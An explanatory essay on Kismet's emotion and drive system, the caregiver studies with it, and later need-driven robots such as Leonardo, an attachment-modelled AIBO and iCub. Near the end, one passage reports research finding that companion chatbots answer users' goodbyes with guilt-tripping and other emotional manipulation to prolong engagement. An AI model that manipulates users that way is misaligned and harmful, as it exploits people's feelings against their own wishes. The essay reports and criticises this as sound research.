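Here α, β and γ range from 0 to 1 and depend on the robot's position along each dimension. "Special" is the weighted sum of the anger, fear and disgust postures, and δ is the sum of their weights (unrelated to the decay term of an emotion process). Each special posture has its greatest weight at its own point in affect space, and the weight falls steadily with distance from that point. Breazeal kept the region around each point small so that the regions would not overlap.

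In the example of the shaken toy, if the weights vary linearly with the robot's position, an arousal of 1200 gives α = 0.98, and a valence and stance of −1000 give β = γ = 0.10. The arousal part of the mixture is then almost entirely the high-arousal posture, and the valence part is 90 per cent unhappy posture. If the point is close enough to the fear posture to give it a weight of 0.8, the stance part is 80 per cent fearful grimace, 18 per cent closed stance and 2 per cent open stance. The resulting expression has wide eyes, perked ears and a grimace.

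The head and neck change along with the face. High arousal makes the robot sit up with its chin slightly raised, and low arousal makes it slouch. An open stance makes it lean forward, and a closed stance makes it shrink back. Valence does not affect its posture.

Because the weights change continuously, the face can pass through many intermediate expressions. Kismet could produce a sly grin by combining a smile with knitted brows, narrowed eyes and folded ears. Its face also showed how strongly it was reacting, since more extreme points in affect space produce more extreme expressions. A caregiver could therefore see distress building and change what she was doing before it became fear. Trials were needed to establish whether untrained people read the faces correctly.

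### What Kismet took from Cathexis

Breazeal describes her emotion system as similar in spirit to Cathexis, an earlier model from MIT. Velásquez (1996) presented it as a general model of emotion for artificial agents and tested it on a simulated toddler called Simon. Cathexis has separate units for anger, fear, sadness, happiness, disgust and surprise. The intensity of each emotion is its previous intensity after decay, plus the contributions of its triggers and of other emotions that excite it, minus the influence of emotions that inhibit it. The program keeps the result between zero and a maximum.

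Cathexis and Kismet both have a distinct unit for each basic emotion, drives that can contribute to emotions, activation thresholds and emotions that fade over time. They differ most in what happens when several emotions are active at once.

Velásquez wanted Cathexis to represent mixed feelings. His example is the runner Uta Pippig, who said after winning the hundredth Boston Marathon that she was very happy and surprised, but also somewhat sad that the race was over and a little fearful because of abdominal pain she had felt while running. In Cathexis, several emotions can be active together, and a complex emotion such as grief can arise from sadness combined with anger and fear. Kismet's winner-take-all rule allows only one emotional state at a time. Breazeal chose this rule because it makes the face easier to read, which matters more than mixed feelings for a robot that depends on its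 caregiver.

Moods also work differently in the two models. In Cathexis, a mood is low-level activity in the units that produce emotions, which makes those emotions easier to trigger. Temperament depends on the units' thresholds, so an anxious agent has a low threshold for fear. In Kismet, the longer-term mood comes from the drives, so it depends more directly on what the caregiver has been doing.

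Velásquez's Cathexis included commands for typical facial expressions, postures and vocal sounds, so Breazeal's claim that it lacks a method for generating expressions needs some qualification. But it had no space like Kismet's, which uses the same three numbers to assess events, represent the robot's state and blend its facial expressions.

Emotions also control less of Kismet's behaviour than they do in Cathexis. Breazeal argues that most behaviours in Cathexis are emotional responses, which suits an agent that must find food and avoid danger. Kismet interacted with friendly people and was contented or interested most of the time. Its behaviour system usually selected its actions, and the emotion system intervened mainly to restore good conditions when the robot had too little or too much stimulation.

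### Are these emotions?

One objection is that Kismet's emotion processes are only control states with emotion words attached. The fear process adds up some numbers and, when the total is high enough, changes the face and turns the head. If a programmer renamed it "process 4", the robot would behave the same way. On this view, the word "fear" describes how Kismet looks to people rather than anything in the software.

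Arbib and Fellous (2004), in *Emotions*, note that appraisal theory explains which conditions produce which emotion, but leaves out the "heat" that emotions get from human biology. This makes it a good basis for programs that let a robot "simulate the appearance of human emotional behavior". They also point out that there is no criterion for saying that a robot has feelings. Kismet's emotion system is largely an appraisal theory implemented in software, so their account of appraisal theory applies to it directly.

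The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose group drew on ethology as Breazeal did, avoids "the seemingly vague word emotions" where he can. He prefers "motivation", the term he observes most ethologists use. Breazeal could have followed the same convention and called fear a motivation to escape.

Velásquez reports an objection from Rolf Pfeifer. Because researchers cannot agree on what an emotion is, Pfeifer suspected that emotions emerge from the working of a whole system rather than being distinct components of it. If so, building a separate unit for fear is a mistake. Velásquez replies that the basic emotions are distinct, having evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss, though he accepts that other emotional states may well be emergent.

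Breazeal does not say that Kismet feels anything. In *Robot in Society* (1999), she called its states "synthetic emotions". In the 2003 paper, she sets the names of the robot's processes in a different typeface and puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she means an analogy with humans or animals.

Breazeal claims that Kismet's emotion processes perform some of the functions of emotions. They assess events, prepare a response, draw the robot towards what benefits it, push it away from what might harm it and show others what is happening. She argues that a robot living among people needs such functions for practical reasons, including learning, attention and looking after itself. Citing the philosopher Aaron Sloman, she says the issue is less whether such robots should have "social and emotive characteristics" than what kind they should have. Her later chapter with Brooks in the collection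 *Who Needs Emotions?* is titled "Robot emotion: a functional perspective".

This answers the objection about names well, because on a functional view a state counts as fear because of its causes and effects, not its label. It does not settle whether Kismet feels anything, but Breazeal does not use it for that. Arbib and Fellous are also closer to her view than their remark about "heat" suggests, since they too propose a functional definition that could include robots. The remaining disagreement is about how many of an emotion's functions a robot must have before the word is accurate.

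Arbib and Fellous distinguish emotion used for communication from emotion that organises behaviour through action selection, attention and learning. Kismet did well on communication, and its emotions had some control over its actions, since fear could interrupt whatever it was doing. It did not learn from its emotions. Breazeal intended joy to reinforce behaviour and sorrow to discourage it, but she lists both as future work.

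This gap weakens the comparison with Damasio's work. Velásquez describes Damasio's patients as having damage to a circuit linking the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Their intelligence seemed intact, but they made terrible decisions at work and in their personal lives. Damasio attributes this to lost access to their emotional learning, the likes and dislikes that people acquire through experience. Kismet's tags may resemble these likes and dislikes, but Breazeal wrote them in advance, so the robot could apply emotional values without being able to acquire them.

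An article that Bownds (2017) quotes on his blog sets a stricter standard, arguing that emotion must be integrated with all of a robot's information processing. It considers a mechanism for biasing other components too limited, and rejects treating emotion as an "add on" that lets a robot report or express its internal state. Kismet only partly meets this standard. Its emotional state could change how it classified a voice, so emotion influenced perception, but the emotion system was still a separate module that mostly acted by biasing behaviour.

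*A functional approach to emotion in autonomous systems* likewise values emotion for helping machines keep functioning in uncertain conditions, and contrasts this with the "media hullabaloo" about emotional robot faces. The contrast is fair for many robots, but Kismet relied on people to correct its drives, so its face helped it keep functioning.

Breazeal also had a practical reason to use emotion words. She wanted Kismet's reactions, and the reasons for them, to match what people expect of living creatures, so that a caregiver would know what to do without reading a manual. When the reporter from Discover saw the robot at Breazeal's workbench, its frown and drooping ears made it look lonely, and the reporter called it needy without putting the word in quotation marks. "Lonely" was a useful description for the caregiver because she knew from it to sit down and face the robot.

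## Did people act as caregivers, and did Kismet learn from them?

The reporter from Discover, who was given no instructions, saw Kismet as needy, but Breazeal needed more evidence than one visitor's reaction. For her design to work, strangers had to read the robot's face correctly and respond in a way that brought its drives back into range. Between 2000 and 2003, she published several small studies of people interacting with Kismet. They suggest that people could usually read its expressions and often cared how it reacted. They provide much less evidence about the drives, and none compared Kismet with a version running without them.

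### Reading the face

Breazeal first tested the expressions with photographs. Twelve children, most or all aged 12, and five adults filled in a questionnaire. None of the adults had seen the robot before, but some of the children knew a little about it from a magazine article. Each of the questionnaire's seven pages showed a colour picture of Kismet, and people chose which of ten words best described its expression. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

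In a second test, seven people, six of them aged 12, watched videos in which Kismet used its posture as well as its face. They chose from seven words, so guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time.

| Expression | Correct from pictures (17 people) | Correct from videos (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 76.5% | 86% |
| Disgust | 70.6% | 86% |
| Fear | 47.1% | 86% |
| Joy | 82.4% | 57% |
| Sorrow | 83.4% | 86% |
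| Surprise | 82.4% | 71% |
| Stern | 53.8% | not included |
| Interest | not included | 71% |

People did far better than chance on every expression. For comparison, Breazeal cites a similar test of Feelix, a robot face made of Lego, in which adults averaged 55 per cent and children 48 per cent.

On average, viewers recognised Kismet's expressions 70.9 per cent of the time in pictures and 77.6 per cent in videos, and Breazeal suggests that movement made them easier to recognise. Movement may have helped, but the video test also offered fewer words to choose from and left out the stern expression, one of the hardest. On the six expressions that appeared in both tests, the averages were 73.7 per cent for pictures and 78.7 per cent for videos. With only seven viewers, one answer changed the score for an expression by 14 points.

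Sorrow and fear matter most for the drives, because a very lonely Kismet looked sad and an over-stimulated one often looked frightened. Sorrow was the easiest expression to recognise in the pictures, and fear was the hardest. Only eight of the 17 people chose "fear" for the frightened face, while three chose "joy" and three chose "surprise". Breazeal thinks people probably chose "joy" because the ends of the lips curved up slightly where they met the motors. A caregiver who mistakes fear for joy may wave the toy harder when the robot is already over-stimulated. In the video, Kismet also cowered, and six of the seven viewers recognised fear.

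Neither test involved the drives directly. The viewers named an expression on a page or a screen, without having to work out what had caused it or do anything about it.

### Praising and scolding

A caregiver could also affect Kismet with her tone of voice. The psychologist Anne Fernald had found that mothers use characteristic pitch patterns when they praise babies, forbid something, call for attention or offer comfort. Praise often has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch. Kismet's software used pitch and loudness, but not the words, to detect these four patterns and neutral speech.

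Breazeal, in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes how the software learned to tell them apart. Two women who often acted as Kismet's caregivers supplied 726 recorded utterances, about 145 of each kind. The program then classified speech in stages:

- It separated soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else, with 93.6 per cent accuracy.
- It told soothing speech from quiet neutral speech with 80.3 per cent accuracy.
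- It divided the louder speech into prohibition, energetic neutral speech, and a group containing both praise and calls for attention, with 92.1 per cent accuracy.
- It separated praise from calls for attention with 70.5 per cent accuracy. This was the hardest step because people use a high, energetic voice for both.

The program made mostly mild errors on 371 new utterances by the same two women. It sometimes classified emotional speech as neutral, but it did not classify praise as scolding. Because the test used the same voices as the training, it could not show how well the program would classify a stranger's speech.

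Breazeal also asked five women, aged 23 to 54, to praise, scold, soothe and alert the robot. They spoke English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian, and one already knew Kismet well. Each woman was to signal when she felt the robot had understood her.

All five watched Kismet's face and posture to decide whether they had succeeded. If the reaction was wrong, they tried again, often with a more exaggerated tone. Breazeal gives a trial-by-trial record for one woman who was new to the robot. Her first four attempts at praise did not get the right response, although Kismet perked its ears and gave a small grin. She raised her pitch, and on the fifth attempt the robot smiled and she said, "That's it". Later, Kismet grinned slightly when she scolded it. She giggled, said that volume would help and spoke louder, and Kismet frowned.

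The women also adjusted how strongly they affected the robot. One scolded Kismet until it dipped its head, then kept scolding in a lower and lower voice until it frowned. Another lowered her own head when Kismet lowered its head, and the two kept copying each other until both looked thoroughly dejected. Several women said they felt "terrible" or "guilty" right after a successful scolding, and some looked at the experimenter in anguish.

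Breazeal's instructions required the women to say when Kismet had understood, which encouraged them to watch its reactions. Their guilt is more interesting because nobody had asked for it. But it is evidence about the voice classifier, the emotion system and the face rather than the drives, since a scolding tone could make Kismet look sad even when all three drives were in range.

### Taking turns in conversation

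In a 2002 article in the *International Journal of Robotics Research*, Breazeal describes the most detailed measurements of people adapting to Kismet. Adults usually begin speaking about a quarter of a second after the other person stops, but Kismet needed a pause of at least half a second, so it used its face and posture to manage the conversation. It looked away or leaned back slightly before speaking, looked to the side to keep its turn during a pause, and raised its brows or leaned forward when it was ready to listen.

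Four people aged 12 to 28, two male and two female, held a "play" conversation with Kismet. They were new to the robot but knew that it only babbled and did not understand English. The recorded conversations lasted about two to six minutes.

At first, people tended to speak in long phrases and expect an immediate answer, and Kismet interrupted them. They then began to use shorter phrases, wait longer and watch for Kismet's raised brows. Across the four conversations, an average of 82.5 per cent of turn changes were smooth, while 10.9 per cent involved interruptions and 6.3 per cent involved awkward pauses.

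Breazeal also measured how long the exchange ran smoothly between clusters of interruptions and pauses. For one participant, the smooth stretches lasted 7, 21, 44 and at least 37 seconds. For another, they included stretches of 53, 18, 58 and 45 seconds, then a final one of at least 80. The stretches generally grew longer, but less steadily than Breazeal's summary implies.

People clearly adjusted to the robot, but the study cannot show how much Kismet's cues contributed. Callers on a delayed telephone line also learn to leave longer gaps, without facial cues such as raised eyebrows. A comparison with a version of Kismet that kept the same pauses but gave no cues would have helped separate the effect of the cues from that of the pauses.

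The study also gives no direct evidence about the drives. In her thesis, Breazeal explains that Kismet's turn-taking came from its behaviour system rather than its emotion system, and that the signals were conversational, not emotional. Someone could learn to take turns with Kismet without noticing the state of its social drive.

### What strangers did about the drives

The most direct evidence about the drives comes from informal observations in the thesis. Sometimes a visitor offered Kismet a brightly coloured toy while the robot was trying to satisfy its social drive. Kismet glanced at the moving toy, then turned away to keep looking for a person. The visitor often then offered another toy. Before long, Kismet's gaze usually settled on the visitor's face, and the visitor began talking to the robot.

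The visitor in this example wanted to please Kismet and could see something was wrong, but did not know at first what the robot needed. A caregiver could learn from its expression that it was unhappy and from its gaze that it preferred her to the toy. Her first guess was wrong, but the outcome was still good for the social drive.

The youngest participant in one set of sessions spent about fifteen minutes moving towards Kismet and away from it. When he stood farther off, the robot made its calling display, and he went closer because he thought it wanted to play. A few earlier visitors had not immediately understood the display, but they approached because it interested them. Breazeal found that people read the display as a request only when Kismet was looking at their faces.

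There is less evidence about what people did when the robot had too much stimulation. In the 2003 paper, Breazeal writes that people typically realise Kismet is distressed when they wave a toy too fast, and back off. She cites her work with Scassellati for such interactions, but the experimenters ran those trials themselves. In the thesis, she says she had never seen how people new to Kismet interpreted its fear and escape responses, because they were too polite to threaten or deliberately annoy it. The drives were meant to get caregivers to do less as well as more, and the first of these went largely untested with strangers.

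Breazeal also acknowledged that people needed five to ten minutes to get used to the robot, and that sessions of twenty to thirty minutes were too short for anyone to see everything it could do. She called for more formal studies with more people.

A useful study would have compared the normal Kismet with a version that showed the same expressions at times unrelated to its drives. If caregivers had played more when the normal Kismet was lonely and less when it was overwhelmed, but had not adjusted their play with the other version, this would have been good evidence that the drives regulated the caregivers' behaviour. Without this comparison, Kismet's big eyes, quick reactions and babyish voice might explain most of what people did.

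### Sixty children meet the robots

The largest study focused more on what children made of the robot than on whether it worked. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes sixty children's visits to the MIT laboratory in the summer of 2001. Sherry Turkle is a clinical psychologist and ethnographer who studies people's relationships with technology. The children came from summer programmes and community organisations, and their families had responded to invitations to a study about what children think of robots. The stated age range was 8 to 13, but the individual cases include girls aged 5 and 7.

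Most children met only one of the robots. Each spent about 20 minutes with it individually, then talked to a researcher and returned for a group session of about 30 minutes. They could do anything that would not hurt themselves or the robot. Turkle and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and qualitative, with no experimental comparison.

Both robots often failed. Kismet sometimes had trouble following eye movements, responding to sounds or making its own, and one of Cog's arms never worked during the study. Most children kept trying, and many made excuses for the robot. Seven-year-old Heather repeatedly told Cog to raise its arm so that she could balance a stuffed toy on it. Every time she succeeded, the arm dropped, but she kept trying until her session ended. More aggressive children tended to get angry with the robots, while gentler ones were sympathetic.

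Children usually treated Cog as a playmate, but many, especially girls, acted like parents towards Kismet. Ten-year-old Marianne repeatedly asked Kismet how it was doing and got no answer. When it finally made some unintelligible sounds, she apologised for not hearing and leaned closer. She sang the alphabet to it and played peek-a-boo. Five-year-old Trisha was too frightened to approach at first. Later she stroked Kismet's eyebrows, told it not to be scared and hugged it before leaving.

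These people willingly took the caregiver's role, but their behaviour complicates the case for the drives. Marianne and Trisha were most patient when Kismet was not responding. A silent robot with a babyish face was enough to start them nurturing it, so they need not have been responding to any accurate signal of its needs.

Their behaviour fits Kaye's account of mothers and babies well. When nine-year-old Mandi asked whether Kismet liked ice cream, it made some sound, and she supplied the meaning herself, as Kaye's mothers did, saying, "I think she said yes".

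Mandi compared Kismet to her six-week-old sister. She thought it had been born from a stomach and had parents, brothers and sisters, and that it learned to speak better with every child who visited. Most children came to see the robots as "sort of alive" because they felt they had a relationship with them. Scassellati showed the children who met Cog how it worked and let them control its movements, but they generally still treated it as alive.

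Many children also believed they had taught Kismet something. Turkle and colleagues describe a similar belief about Furby, a furry talking toy from the late 1990s. Most children aged five to nine thought they were teaching Furby because it started with an invented language and gradually switched to English phrases. But the toy followed a fixed program and would have switched to English even with a child who spoke only French.

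### What Kismet learned

Kismet did not follow a script like Furby's, but the children were wrong about its learning too. By 2001, it could repeat a word on request, most often its own name. Nothing in Breazeal's main accounts of the robot indicates that it learned anything lasting from caregivers, whether about words, people or how to get its drives satisfied.

The original plan, described in *Closing Address*, was to build a robot with infant-like abilities and learning algorithms, then let it acquire social skills through social experience. But the 1998 papers left that learning to later work, and so did Breazeal's thesis, which says it will happen "eventually" or "someday". In 2003, Breazeal still described learning from people as something the robot would ultimately do.

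In her thesis, Breazeal does explain how she expected the learning to work. People could direct Kismet's attention to what mattered in a task. A drive returning to its range could act as a reward, as could a change in the robot's emotional state after praise. A person could then guide Kismet towards a new goal by praising each improvement, without defining success in advance. With experience, Kismet might come to associate the goal itself with a pleasant state. Breazeal calls this idea intriguing but says many details remained to be worked out.

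In Time's article *The Machine Nurturer*, she again said that Kismet "could learn" how to get people to satisfy its needs. She also hoped it would tell old friends from strangers and remember the names of toys so that it could ask for them.

Kismet had one component that learned from human examples, the classifier for tone of voice. Its designers recorded and labelled the examples and trained the classifier on them, whereas a baby discovers for itself that a particular cry brings food.

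The robot also changed its behaviour during a session as its drives rose and fell. Breazeal and Scassellati's *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* describes it losing interest in a caregiver after a while and turning to a toy. These changes made the exchange more flexible, but they gave Kismet no knowledge it could use with the next visitor.

Only the people, therefore, adapted in a lasting way. They learned to pause, exaggerate their voices and read the robot's ears, while Kismet responded to each person by the same rules. Caregiving is valuable to an infant partly because it changes what the infant can do. Kismet could attract that kind of care, but its designers had not yet found a way for the robot to learn from it. Breazeal found one with a later robot, Leonardo.

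### How much did the people supply?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes this imbalance central to her criticism of humanlike machines. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she argues that presentations of such machines tend to hide the human work that makes the machines look independent. For Kismet, this includes the work of its designers and the skill of the people who play with it. She also contrasts the smooth exchanges in Kismet's demonstration videos with her own much less successful meeting with the robot.

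According to Alač (2011), a central question in social robotics is how a robot can achieve social agency. On Suchman's view, part of the answer lies outside the robot. In Kismet's conversations, for example, the exchange became smoother when a participant spoke in shorter phrases and waited for Kismet to raise an eyebrow. An observer who had missed the beginning might have credited the improvement to the robot.

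The setting can also influence how people behave. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2013) notes that studies usually focus more on what a robot does than on first impressions, though these can significantly affect people's later behaviour. The children at MIT had toys to offer the robots, and a clinical researcher and a roboticist were present. If a child seemed anxious or asked for guidance, the researchers might ask what she noticed about Kismet or suggest something to try. The families had also volunteered, so the children were probably more interested in robots than most.

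Still, the robots broke down during these visits, and Turkle and colleagues reported the failures in detail. The children's persistence is impressive partly because the visits were so poorly staged. But it also supports Suchman's main point, since the children had to contribute more when Kismet did less.

Breazeal could accept much of this criticism, because she had designed Kismet to rely on what people contribute. She and Scassellati say openly that the robot exploits people's natural tendency to respond socially. They cite the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen, who found that mothers playing face to face with their babies talk almost entirely about what the baby feels, says and thinks. As in Kaye's account, the mother supplies the meaning, so a robot that depends on people to make sense of its behaviour starts where an infant does.

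This is a good defence of the method, but it depends on the robot learning from people's generous interpretations, as a baby learns from its mother's, and Kismet did not. Suchman's criticism therefore applies more strongly to claims about what Kismet had achieved than to Breazeal's reasons for building it.

### Caring for something that cannot care back

Turkle is concerned with what the relationship does to the person. She and her colleagues use the term *relational artifacts* for Kismet, Cog and toys such as Furby, which appear to have states of mind that depend on how people treat them. Some of these toys displayed their needs explicitly. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet in a plastic egg that reached American children in 1996 or soon after, had four hearts each for hunger and happiness, which its owner had to fill by feeding it and playing with it. In some Japanese versions, a neglected pet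 died.

Turkle and colleagues argue that accepting the role of caretaker is the crucial step in bonding with such an object. This would explain why a machine that needs something can be more compelling than one that only offers help. The children at MIT took Kismet's responses as signs that it enjoyed their company, accepted them and needed them. Turkle goes further in *Alone Together* (2011), arguing that sociable robots offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship. Kismet's social drive could register a moving face, but the robot could not know Trisha, miss her after she left or care whether she was happy.

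One answer is that people often enjoy caring for dolls and fictional characters that cannot care back, usually without harm. But Kismet, unlike a doll, was designed to look sad when a person turned away. The women who apologised after scolding it were affected by its response, even though they were adults taking part in an experiment.

Breazeal's work only partly addresses whether a child would be better or worse off after months with such a robot. She concludes that expressive faces benefit both the robot and the person, because each can adjust to the other, which makes the exchange smoother. She also reports in her thesis that people enjoyed playing with Kismet and told it about their day. These are benefits within a session, and no Kismet study lasted long enough to test the effects of months of contact.

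More recent evidence comes from companion chatbots, which have far more users than Kismet ever had. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot answered the goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, some of these tactics made people engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye.

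The researchers concluded that people stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Needy or coercive messages also provoked some of the strongest backlash, including a greater intention to stop using the app. The experiments show that displays of need can hold someone's attention against that person's own wishes, but they do not show that such displays create lasting attachment, because they measured only what people did and said around a single goodbye.

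Unlike these chatbots, Kismet had drives with an upper limit as well as a lower one. Its face showed the state of those drives, so it could signal a caregiver to play less or let it sleep. A companion app that responds to every goodbye with a reason to stay has only the lower limit. But Breazeal had set the values behind Kismet's behavior by hand, and a robot that learned which expressions brought people back might not keep to them.

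## What did later robots change?

Kismet's drives rose and fell during a visit but did not affect how it treated the next visitor. Later designers kept the idea of an internal variable with a preferred level, but many connected it to learning. Two drives influenced when a robot called Leonardo tried something new and when it practised. A robot dog on a children's play mat called for a person when too much around it was unfamiliar. A simulated robot called Reachy made sounds when it was hungry or thirsty, and people had to work out what each sound meant. These robots learned things that Kismet could not, but their designers mostly left out the need for company.

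### Leonardo's novelty and mastery drives

Breazeal's group at MIT developed Leonardo in the early 2000s. It is about two and a half feet tall and looks like a young imaginary animal. Unlike Kismet, it has arms and can operate toys. It can also follow a pointing hand and recognise a limited set of spoken phrases.

In her thesis, Breazeal had suggested adding a drive for mastery or curiosity to Kismet. Thomaz and Breazeal gave Leonardo separate drives for novelty and mastery in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (2007). Each drive has a value between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and tends to drift towards 0.

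The novelty drive rises whenever the robot perceives a change in its surroundings, and it rises for longer if the change is rare:

duration of the rise = 30 seconds × (1 / frequency of the change)

If frequency is a simple count, a change pushes the drive up for 30 seconds the first time Leonardo sees it, but for only 3 seconds the tenth time.

The mastery drive depends on how well the robot performs the tasks it has learned. The robot's confidence in a task is the fraction of its attempts that succeeded. Mastery is the average confidence across all the tasks it could start from its present situation. If it could start two tasks, and had succeeded in three of four attempts at one and one of four at the other, mastery would be 0.5.

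If Leonardo presses a button on a toy box and the box turns green for the first time, novelty rises sharply, and the robot may create a new task with "make the box green" as its goal. When mastery is low, it may practise by choosing a task it could begin, trying it and updating its confidence. When mastery is high, or when novelty is low because little has happened, it may explore by trying an action on an object. These three behaviours compete with each other, as Kismet's did.

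Mastery affects when Leonardo practises but not what it practises, because it chooses at random among the available tasks. A good student would spend more time on the weakest task. A task that Leonardo could never complete would also keep its average mastery low, and might lead it to practise when it would learn more by exploring.

Leonardo's drives influence which goals it acquires and how often it works on them, but they don't supply the reward for learning. Each task has its own reward, which is 1 if an action achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Thomaz and Breazeal contrast this with earlier curious machines, in which novelty or uncertainty was itself rewarding.

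Leonardo also tries to generalize its tasks. If it has learned separate tasks for switching on a red button in two different places, it can combine them into one that ignores location. It attempts this when two goals differ in at most four features.

A person can influence this process without controlling it. Saying "Look Leo" and naming what has just happened makes the robot more likely to create a task with that name. Suggesting an action makes it more likely to explore, but it may still practise something else. Its face briefly shows surprise when it creates a task, concentration when it practises, happiness when it succeeds and sadness when it fails. These expressions help a teacher judge how the lesson is going.

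### What a teacher added

Thomaz and Breazeal first compared one session in which Leonardo explored alone with one in which a person helped. The toy was a box that changed between red and green when the robot pressed it. Sliding a switch to the right opened the lid if the box was green, and sliding it to the left closed the lid if the box was red.

Over 50 actions on its own, Leonardo learned tasks for all four results: red, green, open and closed. But every task still depended on the box's location, and it didn't learn that it could turn the box green whether the lid was open or closed.

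With a teacher, Leonardo created six tasks, five of them after actions the teacher had suggested. It also learned that it could turn the box red with the lid open or closed, and that the box's location didn't matter for turning it red or opening it. It could learn about location because the teacher moved the box. Leonardo could press, slide and flip things, but those actions would not have moved the box to a new place, so it probably had no chance to learn this alone.

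Thomaz and Cakmak (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, report a larger comparison with nine human teachers and a more complicated box. They asked the teachers to make sure that Leonardo learned to turn a light blue, open the lid and play a song. None of the teachers concentrated on the song, which was the hardest, so the results concern the other two goals. Of twelve differences that the researchers tested, six were statistically significant:

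| Average result | Leonardo alone | Leonardo with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching any of the goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Total tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Tasks related to the blue light | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Tasks related to opening the lid | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Starting situations, out of five, from which it could later open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Actions it later needed to turn the light blue | 2.66 | 1.69 |

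Leonardo reached the chosen goals sooner with teachers but learned a wider range of tasks on its own. Thomaz and Cakmak conclude that the two kinds of learning complement each other. Their work with a smaller robot, Junior, supports this. People were good at showing Junior rare events, such as a box opening when the robot grasped it at just the right angle. But 29 per cent never noticed that some objects tipped over when poked, so they gave Junior no examples of this.

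The comparison somewhat favoured the teachers, because most of the measures concerned goals that they knew and the solitary robot did not. Even after teaching, Leonardo could on average open the lid from fewer than two of the five starting situations.

More importantly, Leonardo had its novelty and mastery drives in both groups of sessions, so the experiments show the effect of adding a teacher but not the effect of the drives. To test the drives, the researchers would have needed a version of Leonardo that chose at random between creating tasks, practising and exploring. Thomaz and Breazeal say that they demonstrate the benefits of combining novelty with mastery, but one solo session and one guided session cannot establish that.

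Neither of Leonardo's drives is social. Leonardo responds to people and learns from them, and its drives make a person useful, but it can satisfy both drives without one as long as the toy box keeps producing surprises. Kismet, by contrast, needed a person to satisfy its social drive.

### A robot dog that asks for comfort

Lola Cañamero, Antoine Hiolle and their colleagues gave people a different role, which was to calm the robot down. They drew on attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, a caregiver is a *secure base* that the infant explores from and returns to when frightened. The caregiver's presence or touch soothes the infant enough to explore again.

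In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions* (2012), Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues applied this idea to AIBO, the robot dog that Sony sold as a pet. Ronald Arkin had already worked with Sony's engineers on an ethological model of AIBO's behaviour, based on real dogs. Hiolle and colleagues replaced the robot's usual behaviour with their own program and let it explore a children's play mat.

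The program regulates one variable, arousal, which depends on how hard the robot finds it to learn what is in front of it. AIBO's camera, distance sensors and touch sensors supply ten readings, which the program turns into a pattern of 100 binary values. One neural network tries to memorise the pattern and reproduce it. The robot's "surprise" is the total difference between the two:

surprise = |X₁ − S₁| + |X₂ − S₂| + … + |Xₙ − Sₙ|

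The X's are the values in the pattern, and the S's are the values the network recalls. Surprise is zero when recall is perfect. A second network sorts patterns into categories, and the program measures how much that network's connections must change to fit the new pattern. Arousal rises with both surprise and the size of this change.

When arousal is low, the robot moves on and looks for something new. When it perceives too many new things, it calls for its caregiver, who can comfort it by touching it or coming into view. This lowers arousal, and the robot goes back to exploring. If nobody comes, it has to cope by itself.

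A caregiver can therefore influence what the robot learns without teaching it anything. The memory network needs time with a pattern to learn it fully. The robot may leave too early if the caregiver comforts it quickly, or stay longer if the caregiver is slow to respond. In their first experiment, Hiolle and colleagues found that the caregiver's behaviour greatly affected what the robot had learned by the end.

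The second experiment gave adults two versions of the robot, a "needy" one that often asked for attention and an "independent" one that asked much less. People recognised the difference and gave the needy robot more care. They also preferred it and showed more positive feelings when they played with it.

The extra care is unsurprising because the needy robot made more requests. People's preference for it is more surprising, because a less demanding robot is less work. The preference fits Turkle and colleagues' argument that becoming a caretaker creates a bond. It also gives companies that want customers to love their robots a reason to make those robots needy.

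*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) describes a robot that can move between the two styles, becoming needier or more independent depending on how the caregiver responds to its calls. Someone who does not want to be disturbed can ignore the robot, and it will come to rely less on asking for help. If a call goes unanswered for long enough, the robot's arousal falls slowly without comfort and it starts exploring again.

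The robot treats a lack of response as information about what the person wants rather than as a reason to try harder, which is roughly the opposite of companion chatbots that answer a goodbye by making the user feel guilty. But a caregiver may also not respond because she is in the next room or hasn't understood the call. A robot that can't tell the difference might stop asking for help she would gladly have given.

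Hiolle and colleagues (2012) say that their AIBO had no explicit drives, only a level of arousal that regulated its behaviour. Like a Kismet drive, arousal had a preferred middle level. It rose only when the robot met something it hadn't yet learned, whereas Kismet's loneliness grew simply as time passed. The AIBO could therefore spend all day alone in a completely familiar room without calling anyone.

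### An anxious robot and an avoidant one

Some of Cañamero's other machines use artificial hormones. According to the survey of related work in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023), these agents have several internal variables to keep in balance but cannot sense their levels directly. Instead, a shortage releases a hormone, which can influence perception, attention and the strength of a behaviour at the same time.

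Mongile, Tanevska and colleagues in Genoa used this approach for iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child. In *Validating a Cortisol-Inspired Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), they gave it a variable called "R-cortisol", after the hormone that rises in people under stress. R-cortisol goes up when the robot receives stressful stimuli and down when it receives comforting ones. The robot's cameras detect faces, expressions and eye contact, and sensors in its skin measure the area and pressure of a touch.

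iCub's designers wrote two profiles, each modelled on a style of attachment in children. Touch comforts the anxious robot and a lack of touch stresses it. It also reacts more readily than the avoidant robot and takes longer to recover. The avoidant robot treats being alone as normal and finds constant touch stressful. Kismet could be lonely at one time and overwhelmed at another, whereas in iCub each problem belongs mainly to one profile.

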